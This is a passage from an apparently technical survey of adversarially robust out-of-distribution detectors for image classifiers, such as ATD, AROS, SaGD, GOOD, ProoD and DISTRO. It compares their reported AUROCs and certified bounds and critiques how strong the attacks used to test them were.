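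The attacks altered only in-distribution images, and the detector's task was to flag the altered ones. The AUROC here is the chance that an unaltered image scores higher than an altered one. Some results for ImageNet-1K, a collection with 1,000 classes, on a ResNet-50 network:

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 4.1% | 70.5% | 60.8% | 22.2% |
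| ODIN | 0.9% | 72.6% | 65.5% | 15.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.7% | 68.4% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 73.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 52.9% | 49.2% | 90.0% |

Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate and credit only the two Mahalanobis methods with a partial ability to detect the attacks.

The figures for PGD are probably low because PGD keeps raising the classifier's loss after the label has changed, so it tends to end at an image that the network mislabels with great confidence. A detector that relies on confidence then ranks the altered image above real photographs. FGSM takes one step and usually stops at a less confident mistake, which is easier to flag. PGD is therefore the stronger attack on these detectors as well as on the classifier, although its objective does not include the detectors.

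The high figures, including the Mahalanobis detector's 99.95%, apply only to attacks that ignore the detector. PGD moved the features of ImageNet images far from every class centre because nothing in its objective kept them close. An adversary who knew about the Mahalanobis detector would add the detector's score to the attack's objective, as in the two-goal attacks that defeated four detectors of adversarial examples.

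The test also includes no altered OOD images, so it cannot show whether an adversary could get a chimpanzee or a house number accepted. Lorenz and colleagues count it as a success when the detector rejects an altered dog photograph, although by their own definition a change that preserves the content leaves an image in the same distribution. Azizmalayeri and colleagues want the detector to keep accepting such a photograph, so figures from the two studies can't be compared.

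They acknowledge the missing attacks. Their paper ends with a roadmap of four levels for testing detectors. The first level uses strong standard attacks, and the fourth uses adaptive attacks and attacks that make OOD images look in-distribution. They ask developers to do at least the first and do not regard withstanding adaptive attacks as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. Carlini and colleagues would object that passing the first level alone is almost no evidence of robustness. Both positions make sense for their purpose, since a first-level test still finds weak detectors with little effort, and most of the detectors tested here failed.

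### ATD

ATD (adversarially trained discriminator) is the detector that Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed after their comparative test. It starts from the HAT network without its last layer, which turns an image x into features f(x). A generator G turns random noise n into fake features, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that features are in-distribution. That probability is the detector score. The discriminator learns to maximise

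(average of log min D(f(x′))) + α · (average of log(1 − max D(f(z′)))) + (1 − α) · (average of log(1 − D(G(n))))

while the generator tries to fool it. The first term covers altered in-distribution images, the second altered photographs of food, used as outliers, and the third the fakes. The fakes need no further alteration because the generator already builds them to deceive the discriminator, and altering them made the detector worse in the developers' tests.

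The claimed AUROCs, under 100 steps of PGD, are as follows.

| In-distribution data | Radius | No attack | In-distribution only | OOD only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 87.7% | 73.4% | 73.9% | 55.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 4/255 | 88.3% | 78.6% | 78.1% | 63.5% |

Much of this robustness comes from the feature extractor. The two-sided AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.9% when an ordinarily trained network replaced HAT. It was 51.1% when HAT was kept but the discriminator was not adversarially trained.

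Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran some checks for gradient masking. AutoAttack lowered the two-sided CIFAR-10 figure only from 69.3% to 68.8%. They also tested ATD on images altered to fool seven of the earlier detectors, and its score never fell below 86.5%. These images were less effective than a direct attack, as expected if the network doesn't mask gradients. But this was a mild test, because each image was made with a single FGSM step on another detector.

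They also found that ATD's AUROC settles after about 50 steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they shrink the steps as they add more, so ten steps and 100 steps can change a pixel value by the same total. With more steps, the search follows the gradient more closely but cannot travel further, so if a flat region lies between the starting image and a harmful one, extra steps do little to help the search cross it.

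ATD's discriminator may end in a sigmoid, as is usual for the type of network it uses. If so, its score can saturate as softmax confidence does, leaving an attacker with no gradient for lowering a high in-distribution score. A better-suited attack would avoid this by targeting the logit or copying the features of another image. The figures for altered in-distribution images would be the first to recheck with such an attack.

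Two later groups used standard attacks to compare ATD with their own defences. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, altered both in-distribution and OOD images at 8/255. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, ATD had an AUROC of 37.1% on CIFAR-100 images and 39.0% on house numbers, but 68.1% on LSUN and 65.9% on iSUN. They attribute part of the difference from earlier results to easier test sets in that work, such as handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. The two results are therefore compatible, since ATD's average of 69.3% may be correct for its eight datasets and still be a poor guide to its performance on OOD images that resemble the training classes.

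In this retest, Mirzaei and Mathis report the same values for ALOE and ATD on LSUN and iSUN whether the in-distribution dataset is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, both before and after the attack. The CIFAR-100 values were probably copied from the CIFAR-10 results, because ALOE's values without an attack, 98.7% and 98.3%, match those that Azizmalayeri and colleagues had reported for CIFAR-10.

### RODEO

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues published RODEO (robust outlier detection via exposing adaptive out-of-distribution samples) in 2024. Like ALOE and ATD, it combines adversarial training with extra outliers, and it needs those outliers to cover the boundary around the in-distribution data. It also uses CLIP, a large pretrained model.

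Mirzaei and Mathis retested it at 8/255 with both kinds of input altered, using 1,000 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| OOD images | In-distribution CIFAR-10 | In-distribution CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| House numbers | 38.2% | 31.4% |
| Places (scenes) | 70.2% | 66.6% |
| LSUN | 85.1% | 63.1% |
| iSUN | 78.7% | 65.6% |

RODEO did worse than chance on two of the five sets and well on scene photographs. On ImageNet-1K, at 4/255, it scored between 15.0% and 19.4% on five OOD sets. Mirzaei and Mathis point out that RODEO's developers originally reported higher figures for a pool of several datasets, including handwritten digits.

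Mirzaei is the first author of both papers, so this retest is not independent. He knows how to run his own method, which makes the low figures more credible, but they also make the successor he was presenting look better. The attacks were general-purpose, so even the higher figures are only upper bounds on RODEO's score against an attack designed for it.

### AROS

The successor is AROS (adversarially robust OOD detection through stability), which claims the highest two-sided figures of the three. Mirzaei and Mathis first train a classifier adversarially on in-distribution images and keep its feature extractor. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and draw unlikely points from it as fake OOD features, so they need no outlier images. The features then pass through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that lets its input z change over time according to

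dz/dt = h(z)

for a fixed time, here T = 5. A final layer turns the result into a probability of being OOD. Training pushes in-distribution and fake OOD features towards separate stable equilibria, so that a slightly altered input should drift back to where the unaltered one would have ended up.

An equilibrium is a point where h(z) = 0. It is stable if all eigenvalues of h's matrix of derivatives at that point have negative real parts. Computing eigenvalues during training takes a lot of computation, so Mirzaei and Mathis use a simpler condition that guarantees stability. Every diagonal entry must be negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (1, −2) meets the condition, and its eigenvalues are about −3.6 and −1.4. Extra terms in the training loss push the layer towards such matrices. As printed,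 one of these terms rewards positive diagonal entries, the opposite of what the condition requires, presumably because of a misprint.

This stability theory can sound like a guarantee against attacks, but it is much weaker than a certificate. Consider the one-dimensional system

dz/dt = z − z³

with stable equilibria at 1 and −1. Let 1 stand for in-distribution and −1 for OOD. An OOD input that starts at −1 and is pushed to −0.1 drifts back to −1. If the adversary can push it to 0.1, it drifts to 1 instead, and the detector accepts it. Stability promises that some neighbourhood of −1 is safe without giving its size. It also concerns changes to features, whereas the adversary's limit applies to pixels, and a small change to pixels can move features a long way. Finally, the loss encourages the condition at training points and does not prove it for any test image.

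The claimed results are still high. At 8/255, with both kinds of input altered and the same PGD attack that RODEO faced, AROS had an AUROC of 80.1% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 67.0% for the reverse. On the other OOD sets, the AUROC was 81.2% to 86.4% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and 67.9% to 70.6% with CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, at 4/255, it was 68.1% to 75.3%. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AutoAttack lowered the AUROC to 78.9%, and a variant called Adaptive AutoAttack lowered it to 76.4%. That variant is also a general-purpose attack, which adapts its search as it runs but isn't tailored to the design of AROS.

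AROS may mask gradients, because an equilibrium that pulls nearby points together also flattens the score around them. In the one-dimensional system, inputs that start at 0.5 and at 1 both end within 0.0001 of 1 after a time of 5. A small shift in a starting point of 1 is multiplied by only 0.000045 by the time it reaches the end point. At 0, on the boundary between the two equilibria, the factor is 148. The score is therefore steep at the boundary and almost flat on either side, much like the flat regions that stopped PGD on GOOD networks. In one dimension the gradient still has the right sign, so PGD would find the boundary. In a network with hundreds of features, rounding and the approximations used to solve the equation could obscure such small gradients.

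The ablation tests give a reason to check. The table shows AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

| Version of AROS | No attack | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| Random noise as fake OOD features | 85.3% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary final layer | 85.6% | 67.3% |
| Ordinary training of the feature extractor | 90.1% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary loss without the stability terms | 81.4% | 17.6% |

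The 56.7% for an ordinarily trained extractor is surprising. The rest of the detector receives only the extractor's features, and an adversary can usually change the features of such a network almost arbitrarily. In the same study, an ordinarily trained classifier had an AUROC of 4.3% with the Mahalanobis score and 0.0% with the softmax confidence, and ATD with an ordinary extractor had 2.9%. The stability layers might be insensitive to the feature changes that fool the other detectors, or there might be images that fool this detector too but that PGD cannot find through those layers.

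The full method raises a similar question. Removing the stability terms lowers the AUROC by 62.5 points, although both versions can use the same feature extractor because the later training stage leaves it unchanged. An attacker could try the images that defeat the version without those terms on the full detector. A more direct test would be a feature adversary attack, which copies the features of an in-distribution image and so bypasses the differential equation. If that attack failed, it would be better evidence of robustness than resistance to more steps of PGD, though not proof.

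Extra steps are of limited use here, for the same reason as with ATD. Mirzaei and Mathis also shrink the steps as their number grows, so each of the 1,000 steps changes a pixel value by only about a fiftieth of a brightness level. The ten random starts help the search more than the extra steps do, though random starts are poor at reaching unusual parts of an image's permitted region.

Ordinary image corruption sometimes lowered AROS's AUROC more than the PGD attack did. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AUROC was 76.5% under shot noise and 80.1% under PGD. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it was 58.6% under JPEG compression and 67.0% under PGD. AUROC under PGD is therefore not a lower bound on performance in ordinary use. These results don't show that PGD missed a more damaging perturbation within the 8/255 limit, because such corruptions can exceed that limit.

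The evidence for AROS's robustness comes from Mirzaei and Mathis's own tests, and their main results all rely on general-purpose attacks.

### The sharpness-aware geometric defence

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* introduces SaGD, a detector with even higher figures. It trains a network to arrange images of each class in two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space. The training images are altered by Jitter, a classifier attack that adds noise to its objective. At each update, SaGD searches for the nearby weights with the highest loss and reduces the loss there, a technique called sharpness-aware minimisation. The score depends on the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image.

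Sharpness-aware minimisation flattens the loss as a function of the weights, which an adversary who can alter only the image cannot change. It may help training converge, as the developers intend, but it does not by itself limit how much changing the pixels can change the detector's score.

SaGD's developers report an average AUROC over six OOD datasets of 94.7% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and 88.1% with CIFAR-100, under PGD at a radius of 8/255 with both in-distribution and OOD inputs altered. They also ran FGSM, Jitter and two other attacks from a standard software toolbox, using ten steps for each iterative attack. A separate table headed "adaptive attacks" covers AutoAttack and a version of PGD with automatic step sizes, under which SaGD kept an AUROC of at least 93.0% on CIFAR-10. Here too, "adaptive" means that the attack adjusts its own settings. These attacks were designed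 for classifiers, and the developers describe none that targets the nearest-neighbour distance.

The results suggest that the attacks' objective was largely unrelated to the detector's score. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC was 87.26% without an attack. Four of the five attacks raised it, including PGD (88.13%) and Jitter (88.15%), and only FGSM lowered it, to 86.78%. A competent attack on the score would not raise the AUROC, because an adversary can always leave the images unchanged. A one-step attack that beats a ten-step one is a classic sign of gradient masking, but with a mismatched objective, FGSM may do better simply because it moves the image further.

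The result was even stranger for a variant of SaGD trained with PGD in place of Jitter, whose AUROC rose from 60.31% without an attack to 95.19% under FGSM. The developers take this as a sign of robustness to that kind of attack, but a better explanation is that the attack altered the two kinds of image in ways that made them easier to tell apart.

Results for detectors tested in several studies show the difference in attack strength. The table compares two-sided PGD attacks at 8/255, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. The second row gives the average over that study's five OOD sets.

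| Study | PGD steps | ATOM | ATD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 100 | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| Mirzaei and Mathis | 1,000 | 3.1% | 54.0% |
| SaGD's developers | 10 | 72.6% | 79.6% |

The OOD datasets differ between the studies, and the networks may too, but these differences can hardly explain a gap of more than 65 points on ATOM. The step count is not a good explanation either, since ten steps brought most of the earlier detectors below chance. Undefended detectors also did well in SaGD's tests. GODIN, a relative of ODIN with no adversarial training, kept an AUROC of 83.8% under PGD, higher than ATD's. SaGD may still be more robust than its competitors, but these experiments cannot show it.

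A feature adversary attack would also be a suitable test of SaGD. The score uses the k-th nearest neighbour, so a good target would lie in a dense cluster of training features. Until someone reports such a test, SaGD's figures measure only its resistance to attacks on a classifier.

### Why a failed standard attack proves little

Ten steps of PGD from one random start is a weak test compared with the attacks on GOOD and ATOM. It is still enough to show that the undefended vision transformer fails, because it found altered images that cut the AUROC to 0.2%, and a better attack could only lower that figure. The same reasoning applies to the failures of ALOE at 8/255 and most of the other detectors in the comparison.

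A detector that survives one attack may still fail against a better one, as ATOM shows. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered only OOD inputs, a CIFAR-100 ATOM network kept an AUROC of 72.8% after 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. Meinke and colleagues had already broken the released CIFAR-100 ATOM network at about a third of that radius.

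## Mathematical guarantees checked against attacks

A certificate is meant to rule out failures like ATOM's, because it also covers altered images that no attack has tried. Attacks are still useful against a certified detector because they show the gap between the highest score they can find and the proven bound. An altered image that scored above its bound would show that the certificate is wrong.

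### Passing ranges through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in a network with a range. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and the radius is 0.1. Then x₁ can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The first layer has two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

To get the highest possible h₁, IBP takes the highest x₁ and the lowest x₂, because x₂ has a negative weight. That gives 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The opposite choice gives the lowest value, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The same method gives a range of 0.2 to 0.6 for h₂. If the network's output is g = h₁ − h₂, then g cannot exceed 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

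In general, with l and u for the lower and upper limits from the previous layer, the new limits are

upper = σ(W⁺u + W⁻l + b)

lower = σ(W⁺l + W⁻u + b)

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, b the constants, and σ is the ReLU.

The bound of 0.7 is correct but loose, since the true maximum of g is 0.5. It combines h₁ = 0.9 with h₂ = 0.2, but the first requires x₁ = 0.6 and the second requires x₁ = 0.4. IBP allows this impossible combination because it computes each unit's range separately, without accounting for the pixels they share. Each further layer can loosen the bound more, so the method works best on fairly shallow networks.

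However, interval bound propagation (IBP) takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, and its bound has a gradient with respect to the weights. Training can therefore lower the bound directly, which tends to produce networks for which the bound is also tight.

### GOOD

GOOD stands for guaranteed OOD detection. Its score is the maximum softmax confidence, which depends only on the differences between logits:

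p_k(x) = 1 / Σ_l exp(−(f_k(x) − f_l(x)))

Bitterwolf and colleagues use IBP to find an upper limit u_kl for each difference f_k − f_l over the permitted region. Putting these limits into the formula gives

confidence ≤ max_k 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl), with u_kk = 0.

Bounding the difference between two logits directly gives a tighter limit than bounding each logit separately. With the two units above, suppose the "dog" logit is h₁ + h₂ and the "truck" logit is h₁. Bounded separately, the "dog" logit is at most 1.5 and the "truck" logit is at least 0.3, which limits the difference to 1.2. But h₁ cancels when the logits are subtracted, so the difference is h₂, which is at most 0.6.

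The confidence bound rises quickly as these limits increase. With ten classes, the confidence is at most 23% if the nine differences for the top class are each at most 1, at most 69% if they are each at most 3, and at most 94% if they are each at most 5.

The limits are very large early in training, so Bitterwolf and colleagues take the largest limit, u, and train on log(u²/2 + 1), which turns a limit of 1,000 into a loss of about 13. They also increase the radius and the weight of this loss gradually, because adding the full loss at once made networks give the same uniform output for every image.

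CIFAR-10 posed another problem because, even after filtering, the outliers from Tiny Images included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. A network can only guarantee low confidence on those pictures by also lowering its confidence on real CIFAR-10 images. GOOD₈₀ therefore applies the certified loss only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest bounds, and trains on the rest without considering alterations. GOOD₁₀₀ applies the certified loss to all outliers. The table gives some of the original results.

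| In-distribution data and radius | Network | OOD images | No attack | Guaranteed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 0.03 | GOOD₁₀₀ | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | GOOD₁₀₀ | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | GOOD₁₀₀ | Handwritten letters | 99.0% | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | GOOD₁₀₀ | CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 54.2% | 54.7% |
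| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | GOOD₈₀ | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 42.3% | 48.2% |

The house-number result is close to ideal. The network classifies 96.3% of house numbers correctly, and no alteration within the radius can bring its AUROC against CIFAR-10 photographs below 98.1%. However, house numbers are easy to tell apart from ordinary photographs. Letters are much closer to digits, and for them the proof guarantees almost nothing. The network's average confidence on unaltered letters is 27.1%, but the average certified upper bound on its confidence after alteration is 99.2%.

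On CIFAR-10, GOOD₁₀₀ has the better guarantee but detects unaltered CIFAR-100 images worse than an ordinary network, which gets 84.3%. GOOD₈₀ avoids this problem but has a weaker guarantee. Its average confidence on CIFAR-10 test images is 64.1%, and the average certified bound on its confidence for CIFAR-100 images is 64.4%, so the scores for the two datasets overlap heavily in the worst case.

### ProoD

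Meinke and colleagues avoid certifying the classifier at all. ProoD has two networks, an ordinary classifier and a small discriminator that estimates the probability d(x) that an image is in-distribution. If it is, the classifier's probabilities apply. If it is not, every one of the K classes is equally likely. The combined probability of class y is

p(y|x) = d(x) · c_y(x) + (1 − d(x)) / K

where c_y(x) is the classifier's probability for y.

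The bound takes three steps. An adversary may be able to push c_y(x) as high as 1 but no higher, so

p(y|x) ≤ d(x) + (1 − d(x)) / K

Collecting the terms in d(x) gives

p(y|x) ≤ ((K − 1)/K) · d(x) + 1/K

The right-hand side increases with d(x), so it is largest where d(x) is highest in the permitted region. With ten classes and a discriminator probability of at most 0.2, the confidence is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28, whatever the classifier outputs.

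In ProoD, only the discriminator needs a certificate, and it has a single output. GOOD has to bound 90 logit differences for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. When Meinke and colleagues tried GOOD's code on CIFAR-100, the networks' accuracy was below 25%. ProoD can use any classifier, and its discriminator for CIFAR has only five layers plus pooling.

The discriminator trains on unaltered in-distribution images and on IBP bounds for the outliers, at a radius of 0.01. Its weights then stay fixed while the classifier trains with outlier exposure on the combined output. Between these stages, the developers add a constant Δ to the discriminator's logit. Without Δ, the discriminator gives almost every input a low probability of being in-distribution, because it was trained as if half of all inputs were worst-case outliers. This hurts detection on unaltered images.

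This constant weakens the guarantee. For CIFAR-10, Δ is 3, which multiplies the odds that an input is in-distribution by about 20. A discriminator bound of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25, which the shift raises to about 5, or a probability of 0.83. The bound on the confidence therefore rises from 0.28 to 0.85. Meinke and colleagues chose Δ using held-out outliers. Among the values with which the detector beat outlier exposure on unaltered outliers, they took the one with the best guarantee. They did not learn Δ during training, because that would have made it large and removed the guarantee.

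An operator can also add a discriminator to a classifier already in use. Adding one to an existing outlier-exposure network for CIFAR-10 gave a guaranteed AUROC of 44.7% on CIFAR-100 images, slightly below the full method's 46.1%.

### How close the attacks come to the bounds

Meinke and colleagues attacked ProoD, its discriminator alone, and retrained GOOD networks. They used the same combination of gradient-based and gradient-free searches that broke ATOM. Each cell below gives the guaranteed AUROC, then the AUROC under attack, for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01.

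| OOD images | ProoD | Discriminator alone | GOOD₈₀ | GOOD₁₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.1%, 46.8% | 57.1%, 57.8% | 47.1%, 57.1% | 48.1%, 49.7% |
| House numbers | 53.3%, 54.1% | 65.6%, 66.4% | 43.4%, 76.8% | 34.9%, 36.3% |
| Classrooms | 58.3%, 59.7% | 71.5%, 72.3% | 70.6%, 93.6% | 74.6%, 75.6% |
| Smooth noise | 38.2%, 38.8% | 49.7%, 50.4% | 72.9%, 89.9% | 76.1%, 78.1% |
| Uniform noise | 35.0%, 94.7% | 46.7%, 46.7% | 83.9%, 98.1% | 86.1%, 89.3% |

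For ProoD on CIFAR-100, the attack found altered images that lower the AUROC to 46.8%, and a stronger attack could lower it by at most another 0.7 points. The weakness is real and not a product of loose bounds, because no proof could guarantee an AUROC above 46.8%.

Meinke and colleagues write that no attack could lower ProoD's adversarial AUROC by more than 1.4 points on any of the OOD sets. This is true of the first four rows, which make up their main comparison, but their additional tests include gaps of 5.5 points on texture images and almost 60 points on uniform noise.

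The gap on uniform noise comes from the classifier. The discriminator's own guaranteed and adversarial AUROCs are both 46.7%, so the attack already raises d(x) about as far as possible. The proof assumes that a change of 0.01 can also make the classifier confident about a noise image, but the attack didn't find such a change. Whether one exists is unknown, though Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack might find it. However, an ordinary classifier, which has no training that would flatten its score around outliers, kept an AUROC of 83.1% on the same noise under the same attack. Some of ProoD's apparent robustness there may therefore be real.

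GOOD₈₀ has a gap of more than 33 points on house numbers, which could mean that the bound is very loose or the attack very weak. Tests on the released GOOD₈₀ network suggest that the attack is at least partly responsible. On CIFAR-100 images, Meinke and colleagues' attack lowered that network's AUROC to 63.9%, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had already lowered it to 48.2%, less than six points above their guarantee. On smooth noise, the two attacks lowered it to 88.5% and 74.1%. The two groups used different samples of images, but their AUROCs without an attack are too similar for sampling to explain the difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues' attack also started from images that had fooled other networks, which may explain why it did better.

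GOOD₁₀₀ has much smaller gaps than GOOD₈₀, probably because its training lowered the bound on every outlier. Training on the bound seems to affect its tightness more than the number of logit differences does.

ProoD is also more predictable to train than ATOM or ACET. In five training runs with Tiny Images as outliers, its guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 images averaged 42.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The method also scales to the larger images of Restricted ImageNet, which has nine groups of animals. There, its guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% for flowers, 65.7% for cars and 67.4% for aircraft, and attacks lowered the AUROC to within half a point of each figure. When CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution dataset, the guarantees are much weaker, between 9.0% and 22.5% on the four main OOD sets, and attacks show that these low figures are accurate.

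### What the guarantee is worth in use

ProoD's guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 images is 46.1%, which is below chance. A constant score gets 50% under the usual tie rule, though it gets 0% under the conservative one. Unlike a constant score, ProoD does detect OOD images, with an AUROC of 89.8% when nobody alters the images.

An operator also has to choose a threshold, and there the guarantee nearly disappears. The table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-10, so lower is better.

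| OOD images | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, guaranteed | ProoD, under attack | Discriminator, no attack | Discriminator, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 48.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 83.9% | 87.5% |
| House numbers | 9.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% | 84.9% |
| Classrooms | 0.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% | 76.7% | 85.3% |
| Smooth noise | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 98.4% |

At this threshold, an adversary can get almost any OOD image past ProoD, and the attacks in the table did so. A guaranteed AUROC above 50% doesn't rule this out. If every OOD image has a certified bound of 0.85 and 58% of in-distribution images score above 0.85, the guaranteed AUROC is 58%. But a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images has to be below 0.85, so the bounds don't guarantee that even one OOD image will be rejected.

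The shift Δ makes the threshold harder to meet. If the threshold were 0.5, ProoD could guarantee rejection only where the discriminator's shifted probability was certain to stay below 0.44, which corresponds to less than 0.04 before the shift.

The discriminator alone has a better guarantee than the complete detector in every row of both tables, which follows from the bound. An in-distribution image with a discriminator probability of 0.9 and a classifier confidence of 0.95 scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865. An OOD image with a discriminator bound of 0.87 has a confidence bound of 0.883, because the proof assumes a classifier confidence of 1. The discriminator alone is therefore guaranteed to rank this pair correctly, but the complete detector is not. Since no in-distribution image can have a classifier confidence above 1, adding the classifier can never improve the guarantee.

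The discriminator trained by Meinke and colleagues has an AUROC of only 62.9% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, and it cannot assign images to classes. Its guaranteed AUROC under attack cannot exceed that figure, because attacks can only make a detector's AUROC worse. Meinke and colleagues point out that better verification methods would help little, since the attacks already come close to the bounds. They also tried ten discriminator designs of different sizes and found that larger ones did no better. A much stronger guarantee would require a certifiable discriminator that is better at recognising OOD images.

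Meinke and colleagues argue that ProoD provides its guarantee with almost no loss in performance. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 94.99%, compared with 94.91% for outlier exposure. Without an attack, its AUROC is 1.3 points lower than outlier exposure's on CIFAR-100 images and one point higher on house numbers. Methods such as ATOM and ACET have no certificate. On three of the four main OOD sets, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC is higher than that of the retrained ATOM and ACET networks under attack. Meinke and colleagues add that the released networks did even worse, but this is not true of the CIFAR-10 ACET network that withstood their attacks.

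The ProoD paper concedes that its FPR95 guarantees are of little value and describes useful ones as beyond all current methods. The second claim is too broad, since the paper's own discriminator guarantees an FPR95 of at most 84.9% on house numbers. The claim is fair if the detector must also classify well and detect unaltered images as reliably as outlier exposure does. ProoD is a small improvement with little downside for someone who would use outlier exposure anyway, but anyone who expects an adversary would still need another defence.

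### Certificates in other distances

CCU (certified certain uncertainty), an earlier method by Meinke and Hein, has a proof that covers a region of a different shape. It combines a classifier with two statistical models, one of in-distribution images and one of outliers, and bounds the confidence within a given Mahalanobis distance of an image. This distance magnifies changes in directions in which the training images hardly vary. To cover every change of up to 0.01 per pixel value, the Mahalanobis region has to contain the corners of a cube with 3,072 dimensions. Each corner is an ordinary distance of √3072 × 0.01 = 0.55 from the image. In a direction where the training images have a standard deviation of 0.01, the Mahalanobis distance is a hundred times as large, or 55. The bound rises with the distance and approaches 100% well before the region is large enough to contain the cube. Even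 for uniform noise, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CCU's bounds, when converted to per-pixel changes, were higher than the network's highest confidence on any in-distribution test image, so its guaranteed AUROC was 0. Under attack, the AUROC on the same noise was 100%. They stress that the guarantee is 0 on noise because the two regions have different shapes, and that CCU's proof still holds for Mahalanobis distance.

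Randomised smoothing also measures changes to an image by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's outputs. The noisy copies of two nearby images have largely overlapping distributions, so the average outputs cannot differ much. This works for any network, including ones too deep for IBP.

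Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use smoothing to bound OOD scores. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average confidence changes by at most 0.8/σ per unit of distance. Write p for the average confidence in the top class and Φ⁻¹(p) for the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For any image with p above 1/2, their theorem states that

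confidence ≤ p + 0.8 · Φ⁻¹(p), for every change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Both the bound and the region where it holds depend on the image. With σ = 0.12, an image with p = 0.6 has a bound of 0.80 within a distance of 0.03. At p = 0.9, the region grows to 0.15, but the bound rises to 1.92, which rules nothing out because confidence cannot exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 when p is about 0.66.

Franco and colleagues compute a "guaranteed AUROC" from these bounds, but it has a different meaning from ProoD's and is not a lower bound on the worst-case AUROC. They give a score of 0 to every image whose p is 1/2 or less, because they say they cannot bound it, but 0 is the most favourable score for an OOD image. For example, an image with p = 0.45 gets a 0, although the limit on how fast the average can change holds for every image and would allow a confidence of up to 0.65 at a distance of 0.03. They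 also use the upper bounds for in-distribution images, which raises those scores. They warn against comparing their figures with those from IBP, but average the two kinds of figure in an overall ranking.

They suggest making the figures comparable by counting only certificates that reach a distance of 0.55, enough to cover changes of 0.01 to every pixel value. With σ = 0.12, that requires a p above 0.999998. But they use 10,000 noisy copies per image and accept a failure probability of 0.001, so even if all the copies agreed, the test could only establish that p is at least about 0.9993. The theorem's bound at that distance would in any case be far above 1.

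DISTRO, the detector that Franco and colleagues propose, has a second certificate with none of these problems. DISTRO combines ProoD's discriminator and classifier with a diffusion denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, which cleans each image before the classifier receives it. The second certificate is the discriminator's IBP certificate, which still holds with the denoiser added because its proof allows for any classifier output. It is not probabilistic, and it covers only OOD images, for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value.

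Franco and colleagues attacked both detectors with Meinke and colleagues' settings. The table gives averages over several OOD sets, including noise.

| In-distribution data | Detector | Guaranteed AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | DISTRO | 59.5% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 37.7% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | DISTRO | 37.5% | 62.8% |

The denoiser raises the figure under attack by 19 points but does not improve the guarantee. The evidence for DISTRO's advantage on this measure therefore comes entirely from an attack designed for a detector without a denoiser. Franco and colleagues note that the noise in a diffusion model makes standard attacks less effective. When they measured classification accuracy, they also ran a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, but the OOD tests used ProoD's settings. An attack that averages gradients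 over the noise might remove much of DISTRO's advantage, and the guarantee would still hold if the figure fell by almost 24 points on CIFAR-10.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, take the median of the noisy scores instead of the average. Their detector, ROSS, works with an existing classifier and score. It also measures how much the noisy scores vary, because they found that OOD images have less stable scores. The measure is the median absolute deviation, v, which is the typical distance of a noisy score from the median m. With t for a threshold that 95% of in-distribution medians exceed, the final score is

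min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/v)

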